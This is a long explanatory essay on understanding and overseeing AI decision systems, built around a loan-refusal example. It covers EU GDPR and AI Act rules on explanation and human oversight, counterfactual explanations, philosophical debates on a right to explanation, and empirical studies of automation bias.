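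Jensen (2025), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, thinks Sullivan has misdescribed the missing evidence. Machine learning models are already grounded in data about the world, unlike a model that someone has made up. People usually lack knowledge of the causes behind the patterns in the data, which Jensen calls mechanism uncertainty. The lender's data might show beyond doubt that borrowers under 25 with a missed payment default more often, but the reason could still be unknown. It might be lower savings, less secure jobs or something else.

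A medical case that Sullivan describes gives some support to each side. Researchers trained a neural network to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that a hospital could send the others home. A more readable model trained on the same data rated patients with asthma as very low risk. This was accurate, but only because hospitals put such patients straight into intensive care. Sending them home would have taken away the treatment that kept them alive. The researchers inferred that the neural network had probably learned the same pattern, and did not deploy it.

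The researchers needed to know a fact about hospitals, which they could not have found by tracing the network's calculations. This fits Sullivan's account, and Jensen's too, since the pattern was real but the cause was missing. But they discovered that something was wrong because they could read the other model. If they had had only the network, however accurate, they might never have thought to ask about asthma.

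### When to defer to an AI system

If an AI system is right more often than the person using it, perhaps she should simply adopt its answers. Lange calls this view AI preemptionism, because the system's output replaces (or pre-empts) the user's own reasons. The argument for it is that mixing in the judgment of someone less reliable will tend to make the result worse. Suppose a lender's model makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 decisions and an officer working alone would make 200. Whether she improves on the model depends on which decisions she overrules:

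| What the officer does | Mistakes in 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|
| Always follows the model | 50 |
| Always follows her own judgment | 200 |
| Overrules 40 decisions, of which 30 were wrong | 30 |
| Overrules 100 decisions, of which 30 were wrong | 90 |

Lange rejects preemptionism and argues that the output should be one reason among others, though often a very strong one. The user should normally defer to a system that has shown itself to be more reliable, but she should hold back or think again if:

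- the question lies outside the area in which people have validated the system
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors
- a human expert or another AI system of similar reliability disagrees
- she has evidence that the system probably didn't take into account

In ordinary cases this leads to the same answer as preemptionism, since the user ends up deferring, but she also has to stay alert for exceptions. If the officer learns that the missed payment on Ana's file belongs to another customer with the same name, then under the last condition she should not rely on the refusal, however good the model's record is. To apply this condition, she has to know what information the model receives, but not how the model processes it. Lange's conditions thus amount to a modest understanding requirement, which the lender could test by planting similar errors among an officer's files.

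Lange hopes that looking for exceptions will also stop experts from losing their skills, but this may be optimistic. Véliz and colleagues warn of automation complacency, the well-documented tendency to overestimate how reliable automated systems are. An officer who meets an exception once a month may stop looking for them. Lange thinks few AI systems in use would easily meet the standard for deference. Those he considers closest include medical imaging tools that have passed rigorous clinical tests, perform a narrow task and let doctors question odd results.

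*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) also holds that reliability gives people only "defeasible reasons" to use a system's outputs, which further evidence can overturn. It applies computational reliabilism to teams of people and AI systems, and counts it as one sign of a team's reliability if the team shows complementarity, meaning that it does better than either would alone. The officer who overrules 40 decisions passes this test, because she and the model make 30 mistakes together and the model would make 50 without her. The officer who overrules 100 fails it. A lender can tell which kind of officer it has by recording the model's recommendations before she changes them, and later checking both those and the final decisions for mistakes.

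## The right to an explanation of a decision

Ana's lender can run its model again with her age set to 25 and tell her the result, but it may not want to. Whether it has to tell her anything depends on where she lives and how it reached its decision.

In the European Union she would start with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. It allows such decisions when they are necessary for a contract, when a law authorizes them, or when the person has explicitly consented. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let her request human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

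Neither article mentions an explanation. The word appears in recital 71, in the preamble, which helps courts interpret the regulation but is not itself binding. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the GDPR therefore gave nobody a right to have a particular decision explained. The Court of Justice of the EU ended the dispute in 2025 with its judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case about a mobile phone contract.

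The word "solely" could have left a large gap, because a lender might have an employee approve whatever the software recommends. The same court had already narrowed this gap in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The judges held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*.

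Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes based on a high-risk system's output. The affected person can ask for an explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. According to a recital reproduced by Springlex (2024), the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights. Credit scoring counts as high-risk (Leaseurope, *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, 2026). But Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and a commentary published by AlgoSoc predicts it will remain "in the shadow" of the GDPR. Article 86 may not help Ana at all while the lender uses its two-line formula, because the Act's recitals, unlike the GDPR, exclude software that only carries out rules written by people.

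### What applies in December 2026

Articles 15 and 22 of the GDPR still apply in their original form. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early draft of the member states' compromise omitted the change, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. The member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026 (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). The European Parliament has not yet agreed its own position, but is expected to do so in February (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*).

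It is less clear when people can use Article 86. The 2026 amendment to the AI Act did not change the article, so the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 applies to it. However, the amendment postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, along with the rules that classify credit-scoring systems as high-risk. A lender could argue that no system is legally high-risk until then, so nobody can use Article 86 yet. Ana could reply that the article refers to systems "listed in Annex III", and that the list already exists. It is hard to say which reading a court would prefer. Even after December 2027, a private lender that keeps an older system without significantly changing its design may be exempt.

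In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses Ana credit to give her its specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. This applies whether a person or a program made the decision, and the lender can't just say that her score was too low. But the official commentary on the regulation lets a lender name a factor without describing how or why it counted against the applicant. "Missed payment" could therefore be a lawful answer, although it wouldn't answer most of Ana's what-if questions. The lender may not leave out a principal reason, but whether Ana's age counts as a principal reason can depend on which other applicants the lender compares her with.

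### A phone contract for €10 a month

In the Austrian case, a mobile phone operator refused a customer, known in the judgment as CK, a €10-a-month contract. Dun & Bradstreet Austria had assessed her automatically and found her credit standing too low. The data protection authority ordered the company to give CK meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that its trade secrets excused it from telling her anything more.

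It had already sent CK a score and stated that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". This explains almost nothing, because if Ana's lender told her that it gave equal weight to her age, income and payment record, she couldn't work out what would have happened if any of them had been different. The information CK received also suggested that her credit standing was very good, yet the operator had refused her on the basis of an assessment that apparently reached the opposite result.

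An Austrian federal court ruled for CK in 2019. The company supplied nothing new, and the Vienna authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that it had done enough. CK sued again, and the court in Vienna appointed an expert to say what the company owed her. The expert's list included:

- the personal data that the company had used
- the mathematical formula
- the value it had assigned to CK on each factor
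- the ranges within which different data received the same value

The expert also wanted CK to receive a list of scores the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so she could check the information. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR required all this.

The judges held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated procedure worked and of its result. They reasoned that the right is meant to let people give their point of view on a decision and contest it, which they cannot do effectively without understanding the reasons for it. The company therefore has to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data in a way that lets her understand which of her data it used, even if the calculation is complicated.

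Sending her a complex formula or describing every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The judges suggested that the Vienna court could accept information about how far different personal data would have changed the result. They also compared translations of "meaningful information". The Dutch word means useful, the Romanian one means relevant, and the English and German words can mean either intelligible or valuable. The judges treated these meanings as complementary, so a company can't satisfy the article with a clear letter that contains no useful information.

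The judges ruled that a company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the information to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the customer may see. They found an Austrian provision incompatible with the GDPR because it generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at risk. In Ana's case, a judge might let the lender withhold the exact number of points but require it to disclose that it deducts more from applicants under 25. Ana could contest the age clause with that information alone.

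### Counterfactual explanations

The judges did not specify how many what-if statements a company must provide, or who chooses them. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Chris Russell had proposed a method for finding such statements in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2018). They wanted people to be able to understand a decision, contest it and get a better result in future. Their method looks for the smallest change to a person's data that would have produced the result she wanted. In symbols, it finds the altered data *x′* that solve

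min over *x′*, max over λ: λ(*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*)

Here *x* is the person's real data, *f* is the model and *y′* is the desired output. The first term penalizes changes that fail to produce this output, and in practice the program raises the weight λ until the output is close enough. The second term, *d*, measures how far the altered data are from the real data:

*d*(*x*, *x′*) = the sum over all inputs *k* of |*xₖ* − *x′ₖ*| / MAD*ₖ*

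MAD stands for median absolute deviation. For income, it is the median of the distances between each applicant's income and the median income. Dividing each change by the MAD for that feature puts euros and years on a common scale, so a change counts as small if applicants commonly differ by that much.

For Ana, let *f* be 1 if the lender approves her and 0 if it refuses her, and let *y′* be 1. Any change that gets her the loan makes the first term zero, and the method picks the change with the smallest distance. Suppose the MAD is €12,500 for income and one for missed payments. For age, suppose it is ten years at a lender with customers of all ages and one year at a lender that mostly serves recent graduates.

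| Change to Ana's data | Score under the rule | Distance, customers of all ages | Distance, mostly recent graduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income of €50,000 | 2 × 5 − 6 = 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| No missed payment | 2 × 4 − 0 = 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Age 25 | 2 × 4 − 3 = 5 | 0.2 | 2 |

The first lender would tell Ana that she would have got the loan at 25. The second would tell her that she needed to earn €50,000. Both lenders use the same scoring rule, and both statements are true, but Ana can use them in quite different ways.

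If she learns about her age, she can wait two years and apply again. She also has evidence that the lender treated her less favourably because she is young, which she would need for a discrimination claim. If she learns only about her income, she knows one way to qualify, though it may be slow and difficult, and she has no reason to suspect an age rule. If she learns about the missed payment, she can't undo it, but she has a reason to check her record. If the payment belongs to another customer with the same name, she can have it corrected and get the loan with a score of 8.

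Even with evidence that her age mattered, Ana might lose her claim. American law, for example, lets a statistically sound scoring system use age as long as it doesn't count against applicants aged 62 or over. A lender there might be able to defend the deduction for under-25s with good data on defaults. Ana would still need to know about the deduction to ask for that data.

Some methods search only for changes that a person can make, so that the result is useful as advice, but advice is not the only purpose of an explanation. Nobody can choose to be older, so a lender using such a method would probably leave out age, and Ana would lack the evidence she needs for a challenge. Wachter and colleagues recommended giving people several different counterfactuals, and for Ana three short sentences would be enough.

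The Austrian judgment also seems to rule out giving Ana only the income figure. She must be able to understand which of her personal data the lender used, and her age is among them. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must understand how the company used the data. A list of inputs with one convenient counterfactual would satisfy at most the first condition.

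Counterfactuals have other limits. They describe a past decision and don't guarantee the outcome of the next one. If the lender raises the pass mark to 6 before Ana turns 25, her score of 5 will no longer be enough. They also hold only if the other facts stay the same. If a more complicated model gave points for time spent in the same job, Ana might move to a job that pays €50,000, lose those points and be refused again.

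Discrimination can also occur without showing up in any counterfactual. Suppose a model never receives Ana's age but penalizes people who opened their first bank account recently. Most of these people are young, though no counterfactual based on the model's inputs would mention age. Ana could learn exactly why the model refused her and still not notice a pattern that an auditor would find by comparing refusal rates for younger and older applicants.

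### Vredenburgh's case for the right

In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that people have a moral right to explanations, separate from any legal right under the GDPR. She bases this right on people's interest in "informed self-advocacy", the ability to represent their own interests and values to decision-makers and to pursue them within an institution. She thinks this interest is especially important in hierarchical institutions that people cannot freely leave. People can't easily do without an employer, a welfare office or, in many cases, a lender.

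Part of this interest concerns the future, because people plan around the rules they expect institutions to apply. Ana may be deciding whether to take a second job, move back in with her parents or wait, and the age clause makes waiting much more attractive. Without an explanation, she might work evenings for two years to reach an income that she will not need by then.

The other part concerns holding institutions to account for what they have already done. Ana cannot point out a mistake in her record if she doesn't know the record mattered, or object to a rule she has never heard of. Austria's social affairs ministry similarly writes in a manual for businesses that an explanation is often a precondition for claiming compensation or going to court (Sozialministerium, 2025).

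Vredenburgh argues that people need both a causal explanation of how an institution's rules led to the outcome and a normative explanation of what justifies those rules. For Ana, the causal explanation would be that the formula deducts six points for a missed payment if the applicant is under 25, which left her below the pass mark. The normative explanation might be that young borrowers who miss one payment are much more likely to default. She needs the normative explanation to judge whether the lender treated her fairly, and the formula doesn't contain it.

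Planning requires information before a decision, but most explanations arrive afterwards. If Ana had known the rule in advance, she might not have applied at 23. The interest in planning therefore seems to support publishing the rules rather than explaining individual refusals. EU law already does part of this, since Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require companies to provide meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision without waiting for a request. But general information is useful to Ana only if she can apply it to herself. She could do this with the lender's formula, but if the lender uses a model that nobody can summarize accurately, she may need someone to run her case through it.

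Vredenburgh thinks the drawbacks of explanations are tolerable. A common worry is that applicants will exploit what they learn. How serious this is depends on what the model rewards. If an applicant learns that paying bills on time raises her score and starts doing so, she becomes a better borrower, and the lender loses nothing. But if a model gives points for owning a particular phone because careful borrowers happen to own it, people can buy the phone without becoming more careful, and the score will predict less well. The lender then has a reason for secrecy, though its customers also have a good reason to ask why a phone should affect their credit.

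### Karlan and Kugelberg's case against it

In *No Right to an Explanation*, Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg distinguish several things that a right to an explanation might entitle people to, and argue that in most cases people have no right to them. They think some versions of the right are superfluous and others are impossible to satisfy.

The objection that the right is impossible to satisfy is convincing if the right is to a complete account of how a large neural network reached its output, because nobody could follow such an account. It is much less convincing against the right described in the Austrian judgment, because the judges did not ask for a description of every step and thought it could be enough to explain whether different data would have changed the result.

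The objection that a right to an explanation is superfluous is harder to answer. Suppose a regulator tests every lender's model for accuracy and discrimination, and every refused applicant can have a trained person review her case. These measures protect people who never ask for an explanation, including those too busy or discouraged to ask. They also counter discrimination that no single applicant could detect. If they make the lender's decisions accurate and fair, it isn't obvious what Ana would gain from also receiving a letter explaining the decision.

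One reason to explain the decision to Ana is that she knows things the regulator and the reviewer don't. A model that passes every test can still refuse her because her file lists another customer's missed payment. The reviewer sees the same file and has no reason to doubt it, but Ana would recognize the mistake immediately if she were told the reason, and she is probably the only person who would.

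Defenders of Karlan and Kugelberg's position could reply that she needs only the right to see her file, not a right to an explanation. The judges in the Austrian case also separated these rights, basing the right to check that personal data are correct on the opening words of Article 15(1) rather than on the right to an explanation. This reply works well for a file with three entries. But credit files can contain hundreds of entries, many trivial, and people with limited time need to know which to check. An explanation that names the missed payment makes the right to see the file much more useful.

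Audits also can't replace explanations when people need to plan. Even if a regulator had approved the age clause as lawful, Ana would still want to know that waiting until 25 would get her the loan. The objection shows that explanations shouldn't be the main protection against unfair models, since audits protect people better, but it doesn't show that explanations are unnecessary for correcting individual mistakes or making plans.

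### What Ana has to understand

This right fits best with the view that understanding is knowledge of what depends on what. That view specifies "meaningful information" as the personal data that affected Ana's refusal and the changes to them that would have got her the loan. She can learn this from a short letter, which someone can check by running the model. The information serves both purposes that Vredenburgh describes. The right is therefore coherent for an applicant who wants to understand one decision in order to plan, correct her record or decide whether to complain.

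The ability view is more useful for testing whether the letter works. A lender can't guarantee that every customer will understand its letter, and the Austrian judgment requires only that the customer *can* understand it. A regulator could show the letter to 50 people with no financial training and ask them whether a 25-year-old with Ana's income and record would get the loan. It could also ask which facts Ana should check if she thought the lender had made a mistake. If many answered wrongly, the lender would have to rewrite the letter. If almost everyone else answered correctly but Ana didn't, a debt adviser could help her.

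The phrase "actually applied" means that the explanation must also be true. A company may leave things out, but it may not describe a different calculation, which is a problem for approximations such as LIME's. A good track record can't replace this explanation. If the model is right in 999 cases out of 1,000, Ana still has no way to find out whether hers is the one it got wrong.

Ana does not need to understand the whole model for any of this, and understanding it would not be enough without the data on her file. The expert in the Austrian case seems to have recognized that both were needed, since the list included CK's own data and values as well as the formula. But Ana does not need the formula if the lender tells her which changes would have got her the loan.

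A letter that gave Ana what she needs could be quite short:

> We refused your application because you scored 2 points and we require 4. We used your age (23), your yearly income (€40,000) and your payment record (one missed payment). With the rest unchanged, you would have got the loan if you had earned €50,000, had no missed payments or been 25. We deduct more points for a missed payment from applicants under 25 because, in our records, they default more often after missing one.

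The lender could produce the first three sentences by running its model a few times. The last sentence would require the lender's records on defaults and an honest account from the managers who chose the rule.

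## Human oversight of high-risk systems

Ana gets an explanation only after the lender has refused her. Article 14 of the AI Act is meant to protect people earlier, by having someone watch a high-risk system while it runs, with the power to correct or stop it.

### What Article 14 asks for

In the European Commission's consolidated text, the article begins with its purpose. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider (usually the company that developed the system) has met the Act's other requirements. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses it), or do both. The system must then enable the people who oversee it to do the following, "as appropriate and proportionate":

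- (a) properly understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it well enough to detect and deal with anomalies
- (b) remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output
- (c) interpret its output correctly
- (d) decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- (e) interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts safely

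For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. The law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

Clause (a) concerns what the system can and cannot do. An overseer could satisfy it without knowing how a neural network turns inputs into outputs. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, also read it as requiring an understanding of limitations but not necessarily of every detail. A recital complicates this reading. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Recital 72*, providers should design systems so that deployers can "understand how the AI system works". But recitals are not binding, and someone can know how a system works in the everyday sense without knowing its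 inner mechanism, as most drivers do with a car.

Sterz and colleagues point out that the list covers interpreting the output but leaves out the input. An officer also needs to be able to spot a wrong input, such as another customer's missed payment on Ana's file.

### What the provider has to tell the overseer

Overseers can learn a system's limits from the provider's instructions for use. Article 13, in the European Commission's published text, requires these instructions to state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, and any known circumstances that could reduce the accuracy or put people at risk. They must also describe the oversight measures Article 14 requires. Providers must include information that helps explain outputs only "where applicable", and figures on how well the system works for particular groups only "when appropriate".

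The figures for groups may be the most useful. Suppose the lender's new opaque model makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 decisions, and half of them concern the 100 applicants who are under 25 and have missed a payment. An officer who has time to check 100 files would come across about five mistakes if she chose files at random. If the instructions listed that group's error rate, she could check those applicants' files instead and come across 25 mistakes, without knowing anything about the model's internal calculations.

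### The timetable after the 2026 amendment

Neither article applies yet. The amending regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), delayed them without changing their wording. They and the other main duties for high-risk systems will apply to credit scoring, hiring and the other uses listed in Annex III from 2 December 2027. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives a later date, 2 August 2028, for AI in products that the safety laws in Annex I already regulate, such as medical devices.

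Older systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. The amendment also moved machinery into a group of products not directly subject to Articles 13 and 14, although factory robots are a standard example of machines that need a stop button. For other regulated products, the Commission may limit how these articles apply where existing safety law protects people at least as well.

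Companies already have a related duty, but the amendment weakened it. They must support the AI literacy of their staff, but they need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The European Commission's *Article 26* will be stricter about overseers, requiring deployers to choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

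### Four conditions for effective oversight

Article 14 requires oversight to be effective but doesn't define "effective". Sterz and colleagues start from the idea that oversight is meant to reduce risk, and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions. The table applies these conditions to a loan officer.

| Condition | What the overseer needs | How the officer could lack it |
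|---|---|---|
| Causal power | An available action that makes a real difference | Her corrections go to an inbox that nobody reads |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge to recognise the risk and know what would reduce it | Nobody has told her where the model is weak |
| Self-control | The ability to choose an action and carry it out | She has reviewed 300 files today and can't concentrate |
| Fitting intentions | The aim of reducing risk, while giving due weight to other interests | Her bonus depends on clearing files quickly |

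On a common philosophical view, the first three conditions together make someone morally responsible for an outcome. Sterz and colleagues therefore summarise their account as "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions". So a company cannot make an employee responsible just by calling her the overseer. If her stop button doesn't work, or she has no way of knowing when to press it, she is not to blame for an accident.

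People's own sense of responsibility seems to follow a similar pattern. *Don't blame me* (2026) found, in an experiment on overseeing a drone, that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a crash. These findings describe how people see their role and don't show how well they perform it.

Most of Article 14 fits the four conditions. Clauses (a) and (c) concern epistemic access, while (d) and (e) concern causal power and self-control. The article contains almost nothing about fitting intentions, which a deployer can undermine without meaning to. For example, if an officer has to write a report every time she overrides the model, she may stop overriding it when her doubts are hard to put into words.

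Clause (b) is the oddest, because an officer can know about automation bias and still give in to it when tired. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act focuses on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, the provider can warn the lender's officers about the bias, but the lender decides how many files they must clear in an hour.

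Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave terms such as "sufficient" knowledge vague, because a factory and an admissions office need different amounts. This is reasonable in a general theory, but a regulator who uses it still has to decide how much is enough for each job.

### The Dagstuhl framework

A seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, produced a more practical scheme. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, present it as common ground for a new field, which is a more modest claim than consensus. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, and divide it into at least three layers:

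- *Real-time oversight* deals with single outputs. A loan officer corrects one refusal before the letter goes out.
- *Systemic oversight* looks for patterns over time. A developer notices that refusals of young applicants have been rising for months, and retrains the model.
- *Compliance oversight* enforces laws and contracts. A compliance officer finds that the lender cannot justify the pattern and orders a change.

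People in these layers need to understand different things. The loan officer could not tell from Ana's file alone that the model treats young applicants more harshly, because the pattern appears only across many files.

In this framework, monitoring can fail because the relevant information does not reach the overseer in time, because she does not notice it, or because she misinterprets it. A warning that arrives after the refusal letter has gone out is too late, and she may not notice one in the corner of a crowded screen. Intervention then depends on whether she has the skill and authority to act, and whether any available action would address the risk.

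Gaube and colleagues applied the framework to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found a risk that two official overseers would each leave the work to the other. The rule that two people must confirm a biometric match could have the same problem unless the two people actually work separately.

### Why better models need better overseers

The framework treats monitoring as signal detection, the task of picking out signals from background noise. An overseer can miss a wrong output or raise a false alarm about a right one. Let *p* be the share of the model's outputs that are wrong, *H* the share of wrong outputs that she overrules, and *F* the share of right outputs that she overrules. If every decision is a yes or a no, overruling a wrong one corrects it and overruling a right one spoils it. The error rate after oversight is then

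*p*(1 − *H*) + (1 − *p*)*F*

This is lower than the model's own error rate only if

*H* / *F* > (1 − *p*) / *p*

If a model is wrong 5 percent of the time, an officer who reviews its decisions can reduce errors only if she is more than 19 times as likely to overrule a wrong decision as a right one. If the model is wrong 1 percent of the time, she must be more than 99 times as likely. The officer in the next table overrules 60 percent of wrong decisions and 2 percent of right ones, so she is 30 times as likely to overrule a wrong decision as a right one.

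| Model's mistakes in 1,000 decisions | Mistakes she misses | New mistakes she makes | Total after oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 80 | 16 | 96 |
| 50 | 20 | 19 | 39 |
| 10 | 4 | About 20 | About 24 |
| 1 | Fewer than 1 | About 20 | About 20 |

She improves the decisions of the first two models and worsens those of the last two, although her ability to tell right decisions from wrong ones hasn't changed. She could demand stronger evidence before overruling a better model, but she would then miss more of its mistakes.

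The table counts all mistakes equally, which is often wrong. If a missed failure could kill a patient and a false alarm takes one minute of a nurse's time, oversight may be worthwhile even for a model that is nearly always right.

### Trials of explanations and oversight

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, reports the best-known early experiments on this subject. About 3,800 people in total estimated the sale prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The researchers varied whether the model used two features of an apartment or eight, and whether participants could see how it weighted them. People who saw the workings of the two-feature model were better at predicting its outputs, but they did not follow its advice more closely. People who could see a model's workings were also worse at noticing and correcting its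 large mistakes, seemingly because the extra information overloaded them. Transparency can therefore make people worse at catching a model's mistakes, which is the overseer's main job, even when it helps them predict its outputs.

Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) later combined the results of 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, on people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Explanations made no significant difference to whether people and AI together outperformed the better of the two.

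Vaccaro found that combinations of people and AI tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the people, and to gain when it wasn't. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) call this counter-intuitive in *Humanwashing*. The signal detection formula makes it less surprising, because a more accurate AI gives people fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers to wrongly change.

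Julia Cecil and colleagues (2024) studied hiring, one of the Act's high-risk uses, in five experiments with 1,403 students and human resources staff. Participants assessed applicants using advice that was sometimes wrong, and wrong advice made their decisions worse. In three of the experiments, some participants also saw heatmaps or charts explaining the AI's advice, but these did little to help them reject the wrong advice.

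These studies mostly used systems much weaker than current ones. A 2025 trial by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues is closer to present practice. They gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose, with recommendations from ChatGPT. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in AI. For half of them, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored about 73 percent, compared with about 85 percent for the others. The trial was small and used written cases, but it is direct evidence that fluent, plausible advice can mislead people with more preparation than many overseers will get.

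*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports on four workshops in which specialists in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check a language model's grades for 82 test answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Participants preferred approaches that told them where to look, such as learning the model's strengths and weaknesses or concentrating on borderline grades. The workshops did not compare how many errors each approach caught, but this preference fits the example of the officer who knows the model's weak spot.

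An overseer's skills may also fade as she uses the system. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4 percent before the centres introduced AI to 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the drop. If the AI did cause it, a certificate of an overseer's skills from her first week would soon be out of date.

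Explanations sometimes help. In an earlier study of X-rays by Gaube and others, doctors who were not specialists in the task benefited from correct advice that came with an explanation. But an overseer matters most when the advice is wrong, and the evidence that explanations help in those cases is weak. Gaube and colleagues conclude in their framework that explainability and transparency "do not guarantee meaningful understanding or reliable intervention".

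### Oversight as an excuse

Ben Green thinks rules like Article 14 can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from around the world and wrote that they rest on "an uninterrogated assumption" (quoted in Wilson et al.) that people can oversee algorithms effectively. If people can't, a government agency can adopt a flawed algorithm, point to the employee who reviews its outputs, and avoid responsibility for the harm it causes. He thinks such policies "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms". He wants institutions to show that people can oversee an algorithm before relying on them to do so.

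Wilson and colleagues extend this criticism to the phrase "human in the loop". They call its careless use "humanwashing", by analogy with "greenwashing". Engineers' diagrams of remotely controlled machines showed an actual loop, in which information flowed from the sensors to a person and instructions flowed back. Most decision systems have no such return path, and the person may be "in the loop" only in the sense of being kept informed. Wilson and colleagues advise readers who meet the phrase to ask what effect the human has and what evidence there is for that effect.

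One worry is that companies will add a token human to avoid the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions, though the SCHUFA judgment has made this harder for lenders.

Sterz and colleagues accept much of Green's evidence but warn against dismissing oversight before anyone has said clearly what it requires. They point out that operators have caught real errors. They cite a study by Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) of an American child welfare hotline where a technical fault had produced some wrong risk scores. The staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. They had other information about each family, so they could notice when a score did not fit that information.

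The four conditions also partly answer Green's worry about blame, because an overseer who lacks power or knowledge is not responsible, and the people who gave her the job are still to blame. His demand for evidence is harder to answer, and there is little reason to resist it. The doctors in Pakistan and the hotline staff were all skilled people reviewing a computer's advice, and nobody could have predicted from their job descriptions which group would catch the errors.

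The objection to the word "loop" is less persuasive, because Gaube and colleagues themselves describe oversight as a control loop in which overseers monitor a system, intervene, and observe what has changed. A lender has such a loop only if something happens when an officer overrules the model.

### Turning Article 14 into a test

The phrase "properly understand" becomes much clearer if it means being able to predict when the system will fail, notice when it has failed, and intervene in time. These are some of the abilities that Speith and colleagues describe, applied to the system's failures. A regulator could then test each clause of Article 14:

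| Clause | Task for the loan officer | What the examiner measures |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Limits | Say which kinds of applicant the model handles badly | Agreement with an audit of past decisions |
| (a) Monitoring | Find errors planted among ordinary files | Share of errors caught, and share of right decisions wrongly challenged |
| (b) Automation bias | Judge similar files with no advice and with wrong advice | How much more often she is wrong when the advice is wrong |
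| (c) Interpretation | Say what a score means for an applicant | Share of correct answers |
| (d) Override | Reverse a wrong decision | Whether the applicant's result actually changes |
| (e) Stop | Halt the model when it malfunctions | Time to a safe stop, and the number of bad decisions sent out before then |

The third row replaces awareness of automation bias with a measure of how much the bias changes decisions. If an officer wrongly refuses 10 percent of good applicants without advice and 35 percent when the model wrongly recommends refusal, the wrong advice has raised her error rate by 25 percentage points.

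The monitoring test should take place during ordinary work, without warning, because an officer who knows she is being tested will look harder than one who has seen nothing go wrong for six weeks. The examiner should plant errors about as rarely as they occur in practice, even though results will take longer. The planted cases should use invented applicants so that no real applicant loses a loan because of the test.

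The other accounts of understanding fit Article 14 less well. Knowing what the outputs depend on is useful, and Article 13 requires providers to supply some of this information, but an officer could learn every figure in the instructions and still be too tired or rushed to notice a mistake. A good track record shows how often the model is right but not which refusals are wrong, and Article 14 is mainly meant to address risks that remain after a system has met the other requirements. The ability standard allows simplified explanations, even partly false ones, as long as officers who use them catch more mistakes.

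Supplying explanations therefore does not meet the standard. A provider could deliver complete instructions and display the most influential inputs beside every score, and the lender's officers might still approve whatever the model recommends. The provider could comply with Article 14 this way because the article requires only that the system *enable* people to understand it. Article 26 requires the lender to choose competent overseers, and the lender could show that it has done so by reporting their results on these tasks.

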